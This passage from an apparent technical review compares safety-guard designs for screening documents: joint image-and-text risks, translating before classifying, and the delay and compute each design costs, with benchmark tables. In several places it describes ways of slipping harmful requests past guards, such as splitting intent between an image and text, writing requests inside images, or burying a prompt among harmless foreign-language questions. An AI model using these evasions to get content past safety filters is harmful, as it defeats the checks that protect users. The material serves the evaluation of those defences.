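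Some joint risks lack this crossed pattern. *Guarding with Judgment* gives the example of two close-up photographs of a lifting sling, one showing frayed material. The user asks either about lifting a load or about using the sling in a lesson with no load. Only the frayed sling paired with the lifting question counts as a risk from the combination. A chain could sort these four pairings by flagging a pair only when both scores are fairly high. But the filters would then have to give raised scores to a photograph of worn fabric and to an ordinary question about lifting, and both would probably cause false alarms on other pages.

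### When a chain can still succeed

The proof covers only chains that reduce each piece to a score before combining them. A developer can instead have a captioning model describe the picture, then pass the description and the original caption together to one text filter. For example, the filter would receive "A jar of honey" followed by "Suitable for a three-month-old baby", which together contain enough information to identify the danger.

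This works only if the description includes the detail that makes the page dangerous. "A glass jar on a kitchen table" is accurate but omits that detail, and a description of the sling would have to mention the fraying. The captioning model normally works without the surrounding text, so it cannot identify which details will matter. The developer could supply that text and prompt the model to describe anything relevant, but the model would then be processing picture and text together, much as a unified guard does.

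Conversion to text should work better when the decisive content is words. If a scanned label names one ingredient and the narration names another, accurate OCR and speech recognition preserve both. The developer must then join the extracted texts before filtering them, because checking each one separately brings back the problem in the proof. Even then, the text filter still has to recognise that the two statements are dangerous together.

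### Labels that teach the wrong lesson

A unified guard avoids the restriction in the proof because it can compute a verdict from the combination itself. Whether it does so depends on its training, and Shieldstral's labels encourage it to judge the image and text separately instead. *Shieldstral* describes three kinds of question for training items with an image and text, which ask whether the image is unsafe alone, whether the text is unsafe alone, and whether the combination is unsafe. The answer to the third is "yes" if either the image or the text is unsafe alone.

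Under that rule, the honey with the baby caption is labelled "no" because both halves are safe. Training on such an item would teach the guard to pass a joint risk. The labelling rule is one of the combination rules that the proof excludes. Its practical advantage is that developers can derive labels for combinations from existing image and text labels, without paying anyone to judge the pairs. Shieldstral may still catch some joint risks through knowledge from its base model, but its safety labels don't train it to detect them.

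Other developers label the combination directly. *SingGuard* trained its guard on harmful requests that its team had split between an image and text, and instructed it to flag a combination with harmful intent even if each half is harmless. A developer could add the same instruction to the prompt of a frontier-model judge at almost no cost, though an instruction may help less than training on examples. In the SafeAtlas-VL dataset, Wang and colleagues rate images, requests and responses separately on a five-level scale. Separate ratings help a reviewer see where the risk lies, but a developer who rated the picture and text in isolation and then added the ratings would fail on the honey example with either a five-level or a two-level scale.

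The most direct approach is in *Guarding with Judgment*, which presents JudiAct, a 4-billion-parameter guard. Part of its training uses groups of four that cross two images with two requests, like the honey table. Two harmful labels can go on four pairings in six ways, and the model must favour the correct placement. The loss for such a group is

loss = −log( exp(S(correct)) / Σ exp(S(placement)) )

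where S is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the labels in a placement, and the bottom line adds up all six placements.

This loss penalises a guard that scores the picture and the text separately. Suppose the guard's log-odds that a pairing is harmful are a picture score plus a text score. The correct placement marks honey with *c* and formula with *d* as harmful, so its total includes each picture score once and each text score once. The opposite placement, honey with *d* and formula with *c*, has the same total. The exponentials of the other four placements' totals average at least as much as the exponential of this total, so the correct placement gets at most one-sixth of the probability, the same as a random guess among the six. The guard can lower its loss further only by using the combination of picture and text.

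Adding this loss raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) only slightly, from 49.2% to 50.5%, on risk that arises from the image and request together. Qwen3-VL-4B, the general model on which JudiAct is based, scored 6.0%, so most of the gain came from having labelled examples of this joint risk. A later training stage raised the score to 52.7%.

JudiAct is still far from reliable. Its test includes 60 groups in which the effect of changing the request depends on the image. JudiAct labelled all four pairings correctly in 19 of these groups, and the two general Qwen3-VL models did so in none. Some of the groups have only one harmful pairing, as in the sling example, so not all of them are as hard as the honey example.

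### SingGuard-Bench: harmful intent split in two

*SingGuard*, from Ant Group, also introduces SingGuard-Bench, a test with 56,340 examples. Of these, 40,663 are images alone, 13,677 combine images with text, and 2,000 test whether a guard follows changes to its policy. To create hidden joint risks, the developers chose a harmful intent and split the evidence for it between an image and text, so that each half looks harmless. Linking the halves may take several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge.

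The team labelled each combination by where the harm lies: in the image only, in the text only, in both, or only in the intent behind them. It published results for larger groups, not for these four subtypes. The closest group to joint risk is the cross-modal attack split, but its scores do not measure joint risk alone because it also includes older tricks, such as writing a request inside an image or shuffling pieces of a picture.

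The table compares recall on ordinary image-and-text items with results on the attack split. The false-positive rates follow from the team's published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Recall, ordinary items | Recall, attacks | False-positive rate, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-2B | 98.6% | 92.1% | 4.9% |
| SingGuard-4B | 96.9% | 67.3% | 6.8% |
| SingGuard-8B | 99.6% | 91.7% | 6.1% |
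| LLaVAShield 7B | 99.7% | 97.7% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 81.0% | 42.8% | 2.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 92.5% | 37.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 97.1% | 26.9% | 0.9% |

All of these models can process an image and text together, but their recall on attacks ranges from 27% to 98%. GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier text-and-image model from the GuardReasoner family, caught more than nine in ten ordinary harmful items but fewer than four in ten attacks. LLaVAShield, a guard for conversations with images, caught nearly everything but also flagged more than a third of the harmless items in the split.

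The comparison between SingGuard-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B is the most informative because both use the Qwen3-VL architecture. Safety training raised recall on attacks from 27% to 92% and the false-positive rate from about 1% to 6%. This is good evidence that a suitable architecture can miss most of these attacks without safety training.

The high scores need some caution because SingGuard's developers built the test. They also produced training data by the same method, splitting harmful intents between image and text, so SingGuard was trained on examples of this type and the other guards may not have been. SingGuard-4B caught far fewer attacks than the smaller 2-billion-parameter model, which suggests that performance depends heavily on details of training. The developers trained the 2-billion-parameter model to imitate the 8-billion one, which may explain why those two score alike. Testing all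 of these guards on joint risks written by an independent team would be useful.

### MM-SafetyBench and its limits

MM-SafetyBench, an older set of 5,040 image-and-text prompts, gives less flattering results for several guards. Nemotron 3.5 missed 45% of them, as noted earlier. Because every prompt is harmful, precision is always 1, and recall follows from the F1 score:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

For Nemotron 3.5, an F1 of 0.71 implies a recall of 0.71/1.29, or 55%, which matches the reported accuracy. Singh and colleagues and *SingGuard* both report an F1 of 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, which implies a recall of about 44%. The other scores in *SingGuard* imply a recall of 79% for SingGuard-8B, 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 99% for LLaVAShield.

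A guard can score well on this test without understanding how text and images combine. One that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall, and LLaVAShield's false alarms on SingGuard-Bench suggest that some of its success comes from flagging too much. ShieldGemma 2, an image-only guard, also reaches a recall of 93%, so the image alone may be enough to recognise many of the unsafe prompts. *Guarding with Judgment* cites earlier work showing that a request often describes the risky content of its image, which lets a model label the pair correctly from the text alone.

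Recall on these prompts may also overstate how much a guard reduces harmful answers. *Guarding with Judgment* placed each guard in front of the same answering model and measured how often MM-SafetyBench prompts still produced a harmful answer. The rate was 41% with no guard, 38% with Llama Guard 4, 35% with Shieldstral and 25% with JudiAct. If Llama Guard 4 had caught 44% of the prompts regardless of whether the answering model would have refused them, the rate would have dropped to about 23%. Most likely, it mainly caught prompts that the model would have refused anyway, although the two experiments may have used different prompts and settings.

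The same experiments include a test closer to the honey example. MSSBench pairs one request with a safe scene and an unsafe scene, so the picture decides whether it is safe to help. A system that ignored the picture would score 50% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes. The answering model scored 57.3% without a guard. Placing a guard in front of it gave these results:

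| Guard | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Shieldstral | 57.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 62.1% |
| JudiAct | 64.7% |

Shieldstral added less than half a point, about what I would expect from its labelling rule. JudiAct did best, but its own developers ran the experiment, and it still scored closer to 50% than to 100%. I would not rely on any of these guards to catch joint risks on the Portuguese page without first testing them on similar pages.

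These tests cover only images and text. Joint risk between a video and its narration is at least as plausible, for example when the speaker calls a step safe while the video shows the wrong chemical. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni can process both, but their published scores cover ordinary harmful clips and give little evidence of how well they detect such combinations.

### When the document doesn't fit in one check

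A unified guard gives a joint verdict only on what it processes in one call. Nemotron 3.5 accepts one image per call, so a developer who wants to check a twenty-page scan has to make twenty calls and merge the verdicts. This is again a chain of filters, with the same model at every step. If page 3 shows the product and page 4 gives the instructions, the proof about the picture and caption also applies to these two pages.

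Splitting the scan also makes false alarms more likely. Nemotron 3.5 had a 6% false-positive rate on DocVQA's document pages. At that rate, a harmless twenty-page scan would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Even at half that chance, a rule that blocks the document if any page is flagged would be unworkable for most archives.

Singh and colleagues attribute these false alarms to documents that resemble private material, such as forms and scanned records. The alarms persisted even though the training data included harmless documents, charts and diagrams. The guard accepts a custom list of categories, so a developer whose policy doesn't cover privacy could leave that category out, which should remove some of the alarms. Switching to Llama Guard 4 would help little. Its average false-positive rate across DocVQA and two other harmless sets was 2.6%,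 compared with 3.0% for Nemotron 3.5, and it missed more of the harmful examples in MM-SafetyBench.

A hybrid might reduce the loss from splitting. The developer could run OCR on the whole scan and send each page image to the guard with the text of the neighbouring pages. The guard would then have the picture from page 3 and the instructions from page 4 in the same call, and an OCR error would matter less because the guard would also receive each page as an image. The extra text makes each check longer and could cause new errors, as the attached Wikipedia passages did in She and colleagues' experiment, so the hybrid needs its own test.

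Separate documents can also create a joint risk. A search may return one page that describes a product and another that gives the dangerous instructions. Both designs miss the connection if they screen each page on its own when it is added to the collection. To catch it, either design must check the retrieved pages together, after the search and before the model answers.

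## Is one multilingual classifier better than translating first?

A developer can classify non-English text directly or translate it into English first. Translating first usually works better for a widely used language when no classifier has been trained on similar text. But most of the evidence comes from social media comments and older classifiers, and there is little data on whether today's multilingual guards would also do better on translated text.

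### Four ways to handle another language

To classify the body text of the Portuguese page, a developer can use a Portuguese classifier, or translate the text into English and use an English classifier (translate-test). The developer can also translate labelled English examples into Portuguese, train a classifier on them, and run it on untranslated Portuguese pages (translate-train). Another option is to prompt a general language model to judge the page, with or without translating it first.

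Both options rely on translation, because developers train most multilingual guards on translated examples. They translate once, before training, and can discard bad translations. Translating first, known as translate-test, sends every new page through the translator, and any error goes straight to the filter. But a guard that learned mainly from translated English may do worse on slang, mixed languages and local references, which are rare in such data.

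### Meta's comparison across 17 languages

The most useful direct comparison is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities. They collected ten datasets in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. They tested 27 pipelines, built from five translators, eight open-source toxicity classifiers and one language-model judge, and measured AUC for all but the judge.

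The results depend on each classifier's training data. A classifier is in-distribution if its developers trained it on data from the same source as the test, and out-of-distribution if they trained it on other data, such as posts from another site or in another language. Most developers have to use out-of-distribution classifiers because few languages have much labelled data.

The table gives the best AUC for each approach in 11 of the languages:

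| Language | Out-of-distribution classifier | In-distribution classifier | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | none | 0.79 |
| Thai | 0.57 | none | 0.67 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
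| Arabic | 0.92 | none | 0.89 |
| Amharic | none | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The Portuguese result comes from translating tweets with GPT-4o and then using an English classifier.

Translating first beat out-of-distribution classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It beat in-distribution classifiers in three of seven (Amharic, German and Turkish), tied in French and Italian, and lost in Spanish and Russian. A developer who already has a classifier trained on similar text therefore has little reason to switch to translating first.

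Four of the 13 wins come from the six languages missing from the table (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), where both approaches scored between 0.38 and 0.49, which is worse than chance. In Malayalam, for example, translation won by 0.45 to 0.38. The five Indian languages all come from one dataset, so a problem with its labels or a different definition of abuse seems more likely than five separate failures.

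Without those six languages, translating first does better in nine of the remaining ten and raises AUC by about 0.1 on average. This strengthens the case for translating major languages, but leaves Amharic as the only evidence for lower-resourced ones. Amharic has the least web text of the languages in the study but the highest score, 0.99, so I would want to see that result repeated before relying on it.

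The team also picked the best pipeline for each language by its test score, which favours translation because it offers more combinations. Only one classifier could handle Thai directly, but there were up to twenty pairings of a translator with a classifier that accepts English. When the team fixed the classifier used after translation, translating first still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages, so this selection explains little of the result.

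Translating first helped more in languages with better translations and in languages with more web text. The trend was stronger for NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation model, than for general language models. *Translate, then Detect* warns that translating first could therefore widen the gap between better- and worse-resourced languages. That is plausible, but the six languages with scores below 0.5 are among the seven with the least web text, and their unreliable scores could explain part of the trend.

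### When the translator refuses

In all 17 languages, the best translation pipeline used a general language model rather than NLLB. Some of these models refuse to translate harmful text, so the classifier receives a refusal instead of the passage and will probably score that as harmless. The most harmful passages are presumably the most likely to be refused, so the pipeline may miss the content it is supposed to catch.

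To reduce refusals, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples. It counted an output as a refusal if a separate classifier assigned a refusal probability above 0.95. The refusal rate fell in every language.

People then checked samples of the original model's flagged outputs in five languages. All the Thai and German outputs were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic, so the automatic measure overstated the problem in some languages. The fine-tuned model translated every text in the samples, but some samples may have had as few as ten texts, so this doesn't prove that refusals had disappeared.

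Fewer refusals did not always lead to better detection. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly better-resourced ones. The fine-tuning sometimes reduced accuracy in lower-resourced languages, perhaps because its examples came mainly from major languages.

Instead of retraining the translator, a developer can send refused texts to a dedicated translation model such as NLLB, which has no chat training to make it refuse. A refusal is only weak evidence of harm, because a cautious translator may also refuse news reports and medical pages, so blocking every refused text would cause false alarms.

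### Small judges and toxic comments

The team also prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether text was toxic. The judge gave only a label, so this comparison uses accuracy instead of AUC. In six of seven lower-resourced languages, the judge did better on English translations than on the originals. A small English classifier applied to the translations beat the judge in six of the seven languages.

I would not use this result to rule out a frontier-model judge. Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than the best current models, and size makes a large difference to how well prompted judges perform. The seven languages are also probably the ones with the least web text. If so, they include all six with AUC below 0.5, where higher accuracy may mean only that a pipeline's share of "toxic" labels happened to suit the dataset.

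The ten datasets cover toxicity and hate speech, so they also can't show how well translation works for technical hazards. Technical instructions may survive translation better than abuse, because chemical names and laboratory terms usually have English equivalents, while slurs and insults often don't. However, a wrong unit or a missing "not" could still change what an instruction means.

### Can a guard learn 100 languages from 13?

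Newer guards are a stronger alternative to translation than the classifiers in Meta's comparison. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard on 13 languages and designed it to work in 100. They started with XLM-R, a language model already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. To choose the 13, they translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's vectors for each language. A clustering algorithm then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.

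Bansal and Mishra translated about 30,000 English training examples into one or two well-resourced languages from each group. They expected training on Hindi to also improve the guard in Marathi, because XLM-R represents the two languages similarly.

The larger version, with 560 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3% in English and 84.8% in 11 lower-resourced languages that were not in its training data. Several of the six test sets consist mainly of harmful requests, so flagging too much barely lowers the score. On Aegis 2.0, which mixes harmful and harmless items, the gap was wider, with about 85% in English and 81% in the other languages.

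In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% on Sindhi, slightly higher than the 85.6% scored by a model trained on Sindhi. But the Sindhi training data was machine-translated, so poor translations may have lowered the second model's score.

Training on a language from the same regional group helped, but more for Indian languages than for East and Southeast Asian ones. On Indian languages, a Hindi-trained model scored 86.3% and a Chinese-trained model scored 82.7%. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model scored less than a point higher than the Hindi-trained one. A model trained on both Hindi and Chinese scored highest in both groups.

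The non-English versions of these six test sets also came from machine translation. They can't settle whether to translate first, because translating such a prompt back into English gives something close to the English original. That makes Bansal and Mishra's results on IndicSafe more informative. This dataset has native-language examples from India, with labels that reflect local norms, and the paper gives F1 scores for both the originals and an English translation:

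| Guard | Original languages | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller version | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| CREST, larger version | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WalledGuard (English only, 0.5 billion parameters) | not tested | 88.1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (17 languages, 2.5 billion parameters) | not tested | 91.4% |

CREST scored about three points higher on the translations, even though its developers designed it for the original languages. An English-only guard of similar size scored higher still. Translating first and using a stronger guard would have worked best on this dataset. This is the closest available comparison of newer guards with and without translation, but it covers only one dataset, and the F1 scores don't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

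### Training directly on more languages

*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on English and ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 examples in each. Most of the text came from Google Translate. The guard's F1 on prompts was 89.1% in English and averaged 87.9% across the Indian languages.

In six related languages left out of training, the average score was about 80%, with individual scores from 75% in Konkani to 84% in Nepali. This suggests that training on a language, even with translated text, adds several points. The benefit was smaller in CREST's experiments, so it probably depends on the language and the base model.

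The paper's figures contradict its claim about false alarms. It reports that IndicGuard flagged 0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. But its percentages match a calculation that counted 449 of the 450 prompts as harmful and only one as harmless. They also imply that the guard flagged 263 prompts. Only 200 are harmful, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 63 of the harmless ones, or about a quarter.

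A multilingual guard can also learn to treat the language itself as a warning sign. If most of the Thai examples in its training data are attacks, it may start to flag harmless Thai pages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to prevent this by generating both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages. It also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, so that neither the language nor the vocabulary reveals the label.

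HaloGuard averages an F1 of 90.9% with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.0% with 4 billion. These averages cover seven general sets of prompts, so they don't show how well the guard works in any particular language. A developer can check for language bias by measuring the false-positive rate on ordinary pages in each language. Recall on translated attacks would not reveal this bias because it doesn't measure false positives.

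### The same passage in two languages

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, measure whether a guard treats translations of the same prompt alike. Their cross-lingual consistency score is the share of parallel examples that get the same label in both languages. Suppose a guard checks 100 harmful passages in English and Portuguese:

| | Flagged in Portuguese | Passed in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
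| Flagged in English | 66 | 14 |
| Passed in English | 4 | 16 |

The verdicts match for 66 + 16 = 82 passages, so consistency is 82%. The language changes the verdict on the other 18. Recall is 80% in English and 70% in Portuguese, so comparing only the recalls would suggest that the language matters for about ten passages.

A guard can be highly consistent and still be inaccurate. The 16 passages the guard missed in both languages count as consistent, and a guard that passed everything would score 100%. Developers should therefore report consistency together with recall and the false-positive rate.

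The table also shows that recall rises to 84% if the guard checks both the Portuguese original and an accurate English translation, and the software blocks the passage when the guard flags either one. The false-positive rate would also rise, and poor translations would reduce the gain in recall.

MrGuard has 8 billion parameters and writes an explanation before its verdict. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. They report that it was more consistent than other guards on XSafety, which contains the same prompts in several languages, particularly for harmful prompts. Its F1 on XSafety was 92.7% in English and averaged 92.1% across French, Hindi and Japanese, none of which were in its training data. The team counted every prompt as harmful, so these scores imply recalls of about 86% and 85% but do not measure false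 alarms.

In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to retrieved documents, they placed each harmful prompt between harmless questions in Vietnamese. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's average F1 dropped from 77% to 9%, which corresponds to a recall of about 5%. MrGuard's dropped only from 96.5% to 92.4%, although on XSafety it dropped from 93.5% to 81.1%.

A harmful paragraph in a long foreign-language page is a similar case. Translating the whole page would remove the mixture of languages but leave the harmless text around the paragraph. The experiment changed both the language mixture and the surrounding text at once, so it is unclear how much translation would have helped Llama Guard 3.

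### What translated training data misses

Translated examples cover only the harms in the originals. An English example about race won't teach a guard to recognise a caste slur, and a translated threat may use wording that no native speaker would choose. CultureGuard, a 2025 dataset and guard model from NVIDIA, is meant to fill this gap with "culture-adaptive" examples involving local identities, customs and sensitivities.

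Bramhecha and colleagues built much of IndicGuard's data from CultureGuard's dataset. They translated its Hindi culture-adaptive examples into the other Indian languages. This keeps some regional context, but an example that is natural in Hindi may still be foreign to a Tamil or Malayalam speaker. IndicGuard's average F1 on replies was 82.5% for culture-adaptive examples and 86.9% for generic ones. The team reports that IndicGuard beats CultureGuard by about 5.6 points overall. IndicGuard's training and test data came from the same translation process, so part of that lead may come from their shared style.

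Localising examples can introduce new errors. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate prompts and then write versions with local slang, places and institutions. One native speaker per language rated the results from 0 to 2. A score of 2 meant that both the safety label and the meaning were preserved, 1 meant that only the label was preserved, and 0 meant that the label had changed. For Arabic, plain translations averaged 1.98, localised versions 1.67, and the hardest localised versions 1.32. People who know the language therefore need to check automatic localisation.

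In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation. They used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages. Language models then wrote queries and replies directly in 13 language settings, including English, Portuguese and Canadian French. The queries are of two types: simple ones break a rule openly, while refined ones hide the violation in a professional or bureaucratic enquiry with local details.

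The first column below shows average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks, and the others show F1 on BabelSafe:

| Guard | Older benchmarks | Simple queries | Refined queries | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77% | 71% | 34% | 33% |
| CultureGuard's model | 76% | 62% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69% | 61% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (with the rule) | 71% | 85% | 84% | 61% |
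| BabelGuard 1.5B | 79% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| BabelGuard 7B (with the rule) | 82% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Most existing guards missed nearly all the refined violations. Training with translated data probably doesn't fully explain this, because the BabelSafe averages include English, and some of the rules concern obligations on AI developers that ordinary harm categories don't cover. The two guards marked "with the rule" received the relevant rule alongside each item. BabelGuard's 1.5-billion-parameter version did not, but it was trained on BabelSafe data. The other guards' low scores probably reflect unfamiliar rules at least as much as unfamiliar languages.

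If Portuguese regulations define what is harmful on the Portuguese page, a developer may gain more from giving the guard those regulations than from translating the page.

BabelSafe's examples are synthetic too. At least four of five language models had to agree on each label, and in a sample, human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the final labels. Generating examples directly in the target language avoids translation errors, but the examples can differ from what people in that country write.

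### Foreign-language text in images and speech

In a chain, a scanned Thai page goes through OCR and then translation before it reaches the classifier. Both steps can introduce errors, but most tests treat the two problems separately. Thai has no spaces between words and uses small vowel and tone marks above and below the letters, so an OCR system that misses a mark can change a word before translation. Even on clean Thai tweets, the best translation pipeline in *Translate, then Detect* had an AUC of only 0.67.

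A unified guard skips OCR and translation, but it has to read Thai text in images through its image encoder. Good results on typed Thai don't show that it can. Nemotron 3.5's human-written prompts were originally in English, and NVIDIA used machine translation for the other languages in its training data. Translating a prompt doesn't change the words in the accompanying image, so the guard may have learned little about non-English signs, labels and scans from its multilingual prompts.

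A developer could easily overlook this gap in IndicGuard. It uses Google's Gemma 3, which accepts images, but freezes the image layers and trains only on text. The guard may be able to process a scanned Hindi page, but its strong Hindi scores are for typed text.

Few published tests cover harmful content that is both in another language and in an image or recording. Developers can start to fill this gap themselves by checking the same passages in four versions. Suppose a guard has these recalls:

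| | Typed text | Scanned page |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 85% |
| Thai | 80% | not yet measured |

If the language and the scan reduced recall independently, expected recall on scanned Thai would be 0.90 × (0.80/0.90) × (0.85/0.90), or about 76%. A measured recall of 50% would point to a problem with Thai writing in images that didn't show up in either separate test. The developer could then run Thai OCR and give the guard the extracted text along with the image.

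Speech has the same gap. MultiGuard's audio tests used synthetic speech. MuTox contains real recordings in many languages, but the overall scores of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni on it don't show which languages each guard fails in.

Some speech recognisers, including Whisper, can turn the narrated clip on the Portuguese page directly into English text. This saves a step but leaves no Portuguese transcript for a reviewer to compare with the recording, so a harmful phrase lost in translation would be harder to trace.

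## What does each design cost in computing and delay?

Delay is how long the answering model waits for a verdict, and compute is how much processor time the verdict takes. The number of models in a design affects both less than one might expect. A guard that writes out its reasoning can take more than ten times as long as one that outputs only a label, and checking a three-minute recording can delay a page longer than checking all its text and pictures. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more. This can remove most of the compute, but it can also bring back the gaps between formats.

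### Adding up the delay

When one step needs the output of another, their delays add up. When several branches run at the same time, the page waits only for the slowest:

serial delay = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

parallel delay = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Compute is the sum in both cases, so running branches in parallel saves time but not processor hours.

For the Portuguese page, we assume a filter chain takes 0.1 seconds to split the page and then runs six branches. All the times below are assumptions, and only the text filter's time is close to a published measurement.

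| Branch | Steps, in seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Body text | Translation 1.0, text filter 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Scanned table | OCR 1.0, translation 0.5, text filter 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Diagram labels | OCR 0.5, translation 0.3, text filter 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Diagram picture | Image filter 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Narration | Speech recognition 6.0, translation 1.5, text filter 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Video frames | Image filter on 16 frames 2.0 | 2.0 |

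The branches take 13.6 seconds when run one after another, including the split. They take 7.7 seconds in parallel, because the narration takes the longest to process. In that setup, doubling the speed of speech recognition would save three seconds, but speeding up OCR the same way would save nothing. Without the clip, the page would be ready in 1.7 seconds.

If a unified guard model needs 3.0 seconds to process the whole page and 0.02 seconds for each token it writes, a one-token verdict takes about 3.0 seconds. If the guard first writes 177 tokens of reasoning, the average for GuardReasoner-Omni, the verdict takes 6.5 seconds and the guard loses most of its lead over the parallel chain. A frontier-model judge that needs 5.0 seconds to process the page and writes at the same speed would take 5.0 seconds with a one-token verdict and 8.5 seconds with the same reasoning. An activation probe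 adds almost no delay.

Most multimodal guards don't accept audio, so a more realistic arrangement is a text-and-image guard with a speech recogniser in front of it. The guard can't judge the page as a whole until it has the transcript. With 6.0 seconds for speech recognition and an assumed 1.5 seconds for the guard, the delay is 7.5 seconds, about the same as for the chain. The developer could have the guard check the rest of the page while the recogniser runs and then check the transcript, but this would save little more than a second, and the guard would no longer judge everything together.

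Delay matters only if someone is waiting. A developer who maintains a stored collection can screen each document once, when it enters the collection, and spread the compute over every later search that returns it. Pages from a live web search can't be screened in advance, and a check on several retrieved pages together can start only after the search.

### Measured times for text

Zhao and colleagues timed their own BabelGuard models and other guards on one NVIDIA A100 processor with 80 GB of memory. The figures are averages over BabelSafe and six older benchmarks, all of them text:

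| Guard | Seconds per item |
|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 0.021 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.053 |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 0.055 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.111 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.225 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.279 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.330 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.773 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 1.460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13.263 |

Model size explains only part of the difference in delay. The smallest Qwen3Guard takes twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, most likely because its verdicts are longer in tokens. The smaller BabelGuard outputs one word. The larger one also lists the rules that the content breaks and adds a short explanation, and it takes 27 times as long with less than five times the parameters. The slowest model, gpt-oss-safeguard, generates written reasoning before its answer.

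Part of BabelGuard's ninefold lead over gpt-oss-safeguard comes from using a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once instead of writing them strictly in order. Its delay per token was about 1.5 times lower than that of a conventional 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained in the same way.

Some guards generate no text. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of encoders, models that process a text together with a list of candidate labels and score every label in a single pass. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, the median delay was 9 milliseconds for the smallest English model, 16 for its multilingual counterpart and 26 for the largest model. In the same run, Qwen3Guard 8B took 91 milliseconds and CultureGuard's 8-billion-parameter model took 98. Stepanov and Smechov claim that all four Opir models are at least ten times faster than CultureGuard's,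 but by their own figures only the smallest is. The other three are four to seven times faster.

A model that checks a single page faster can still take longer to process a whole collection. On 1,024-token inputs, the largest Opir encoder processed 51 items per second and Qwen3Guard 8B processed 65, although Opir returned each result in less than a third of the time. On 64-token inputs, Opir processed 354 items per second and Qwen3Guard processed 76. For a developer who wants to screen an archive overnight, throughput on inputs as long as the archive's pages is therefore a more useful measure than delay on short messages.

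The generative guards in this test were barely slower on longer inputs. The delay of CultureGuard's model rose by 3% when inputs grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. This is encouraging for documents, but 1,024 tokens is only about a page and a half of English, and computation grows at least in proportion to input length.

Absolute times don't carry over well from one setup to another. The three guards measured in both studies ran 2.5 to 4 times faster in Stepanov and Smechov's test than in Zhao and colleagues'. The two teams used different serving software and inputs, and Stepanov and Smechov's log doesn't include the hardware. The three guards finished in the same order both times, so the ratios within one table are probably more reliable than any single figure.

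Neither team timed OCR, speech recognition or image input, so the converter times for the Portuguese page are assumptions. A developer should measure these times on typical scans and recordings before choosing a design for its speed.

### One token or several hundred

A transformer can process all the tokens of its input in one pass, because it has them all from the start. It has to write its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and every token requires another pass through the network. To a first approximation,

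delay = time to process the input + number of output tokens × time per token

A one-token verdict pays for the second part once, and written reasoning pays for it hundreds of times.

*SingGuard* lets the developer choose how much the guard writes. In fast mode, the guard prints "safe" or "unsafe" and the category. In slow mode, it prints a first label, marks each policy rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives a final answer, so a longer policy means a longer output. In hybrid mode, it prints the first label and stops there if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it continues as in slow mode.

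The guard computes its confidence from the probabilities of the two labels alone:

s = p(chosen label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

The guard stops if s is at least τ, a threshold that the developer sets. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Then s = 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. With τ at 0.75, the guard stops and the verdict is "unsafe". With τ at 0.90, it goes on to reason and may change its verdict.

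The table gives each mode's time per item and average F1 on ordinary test sets. The last column shows accuracy on a test in which the developers changed the policy.

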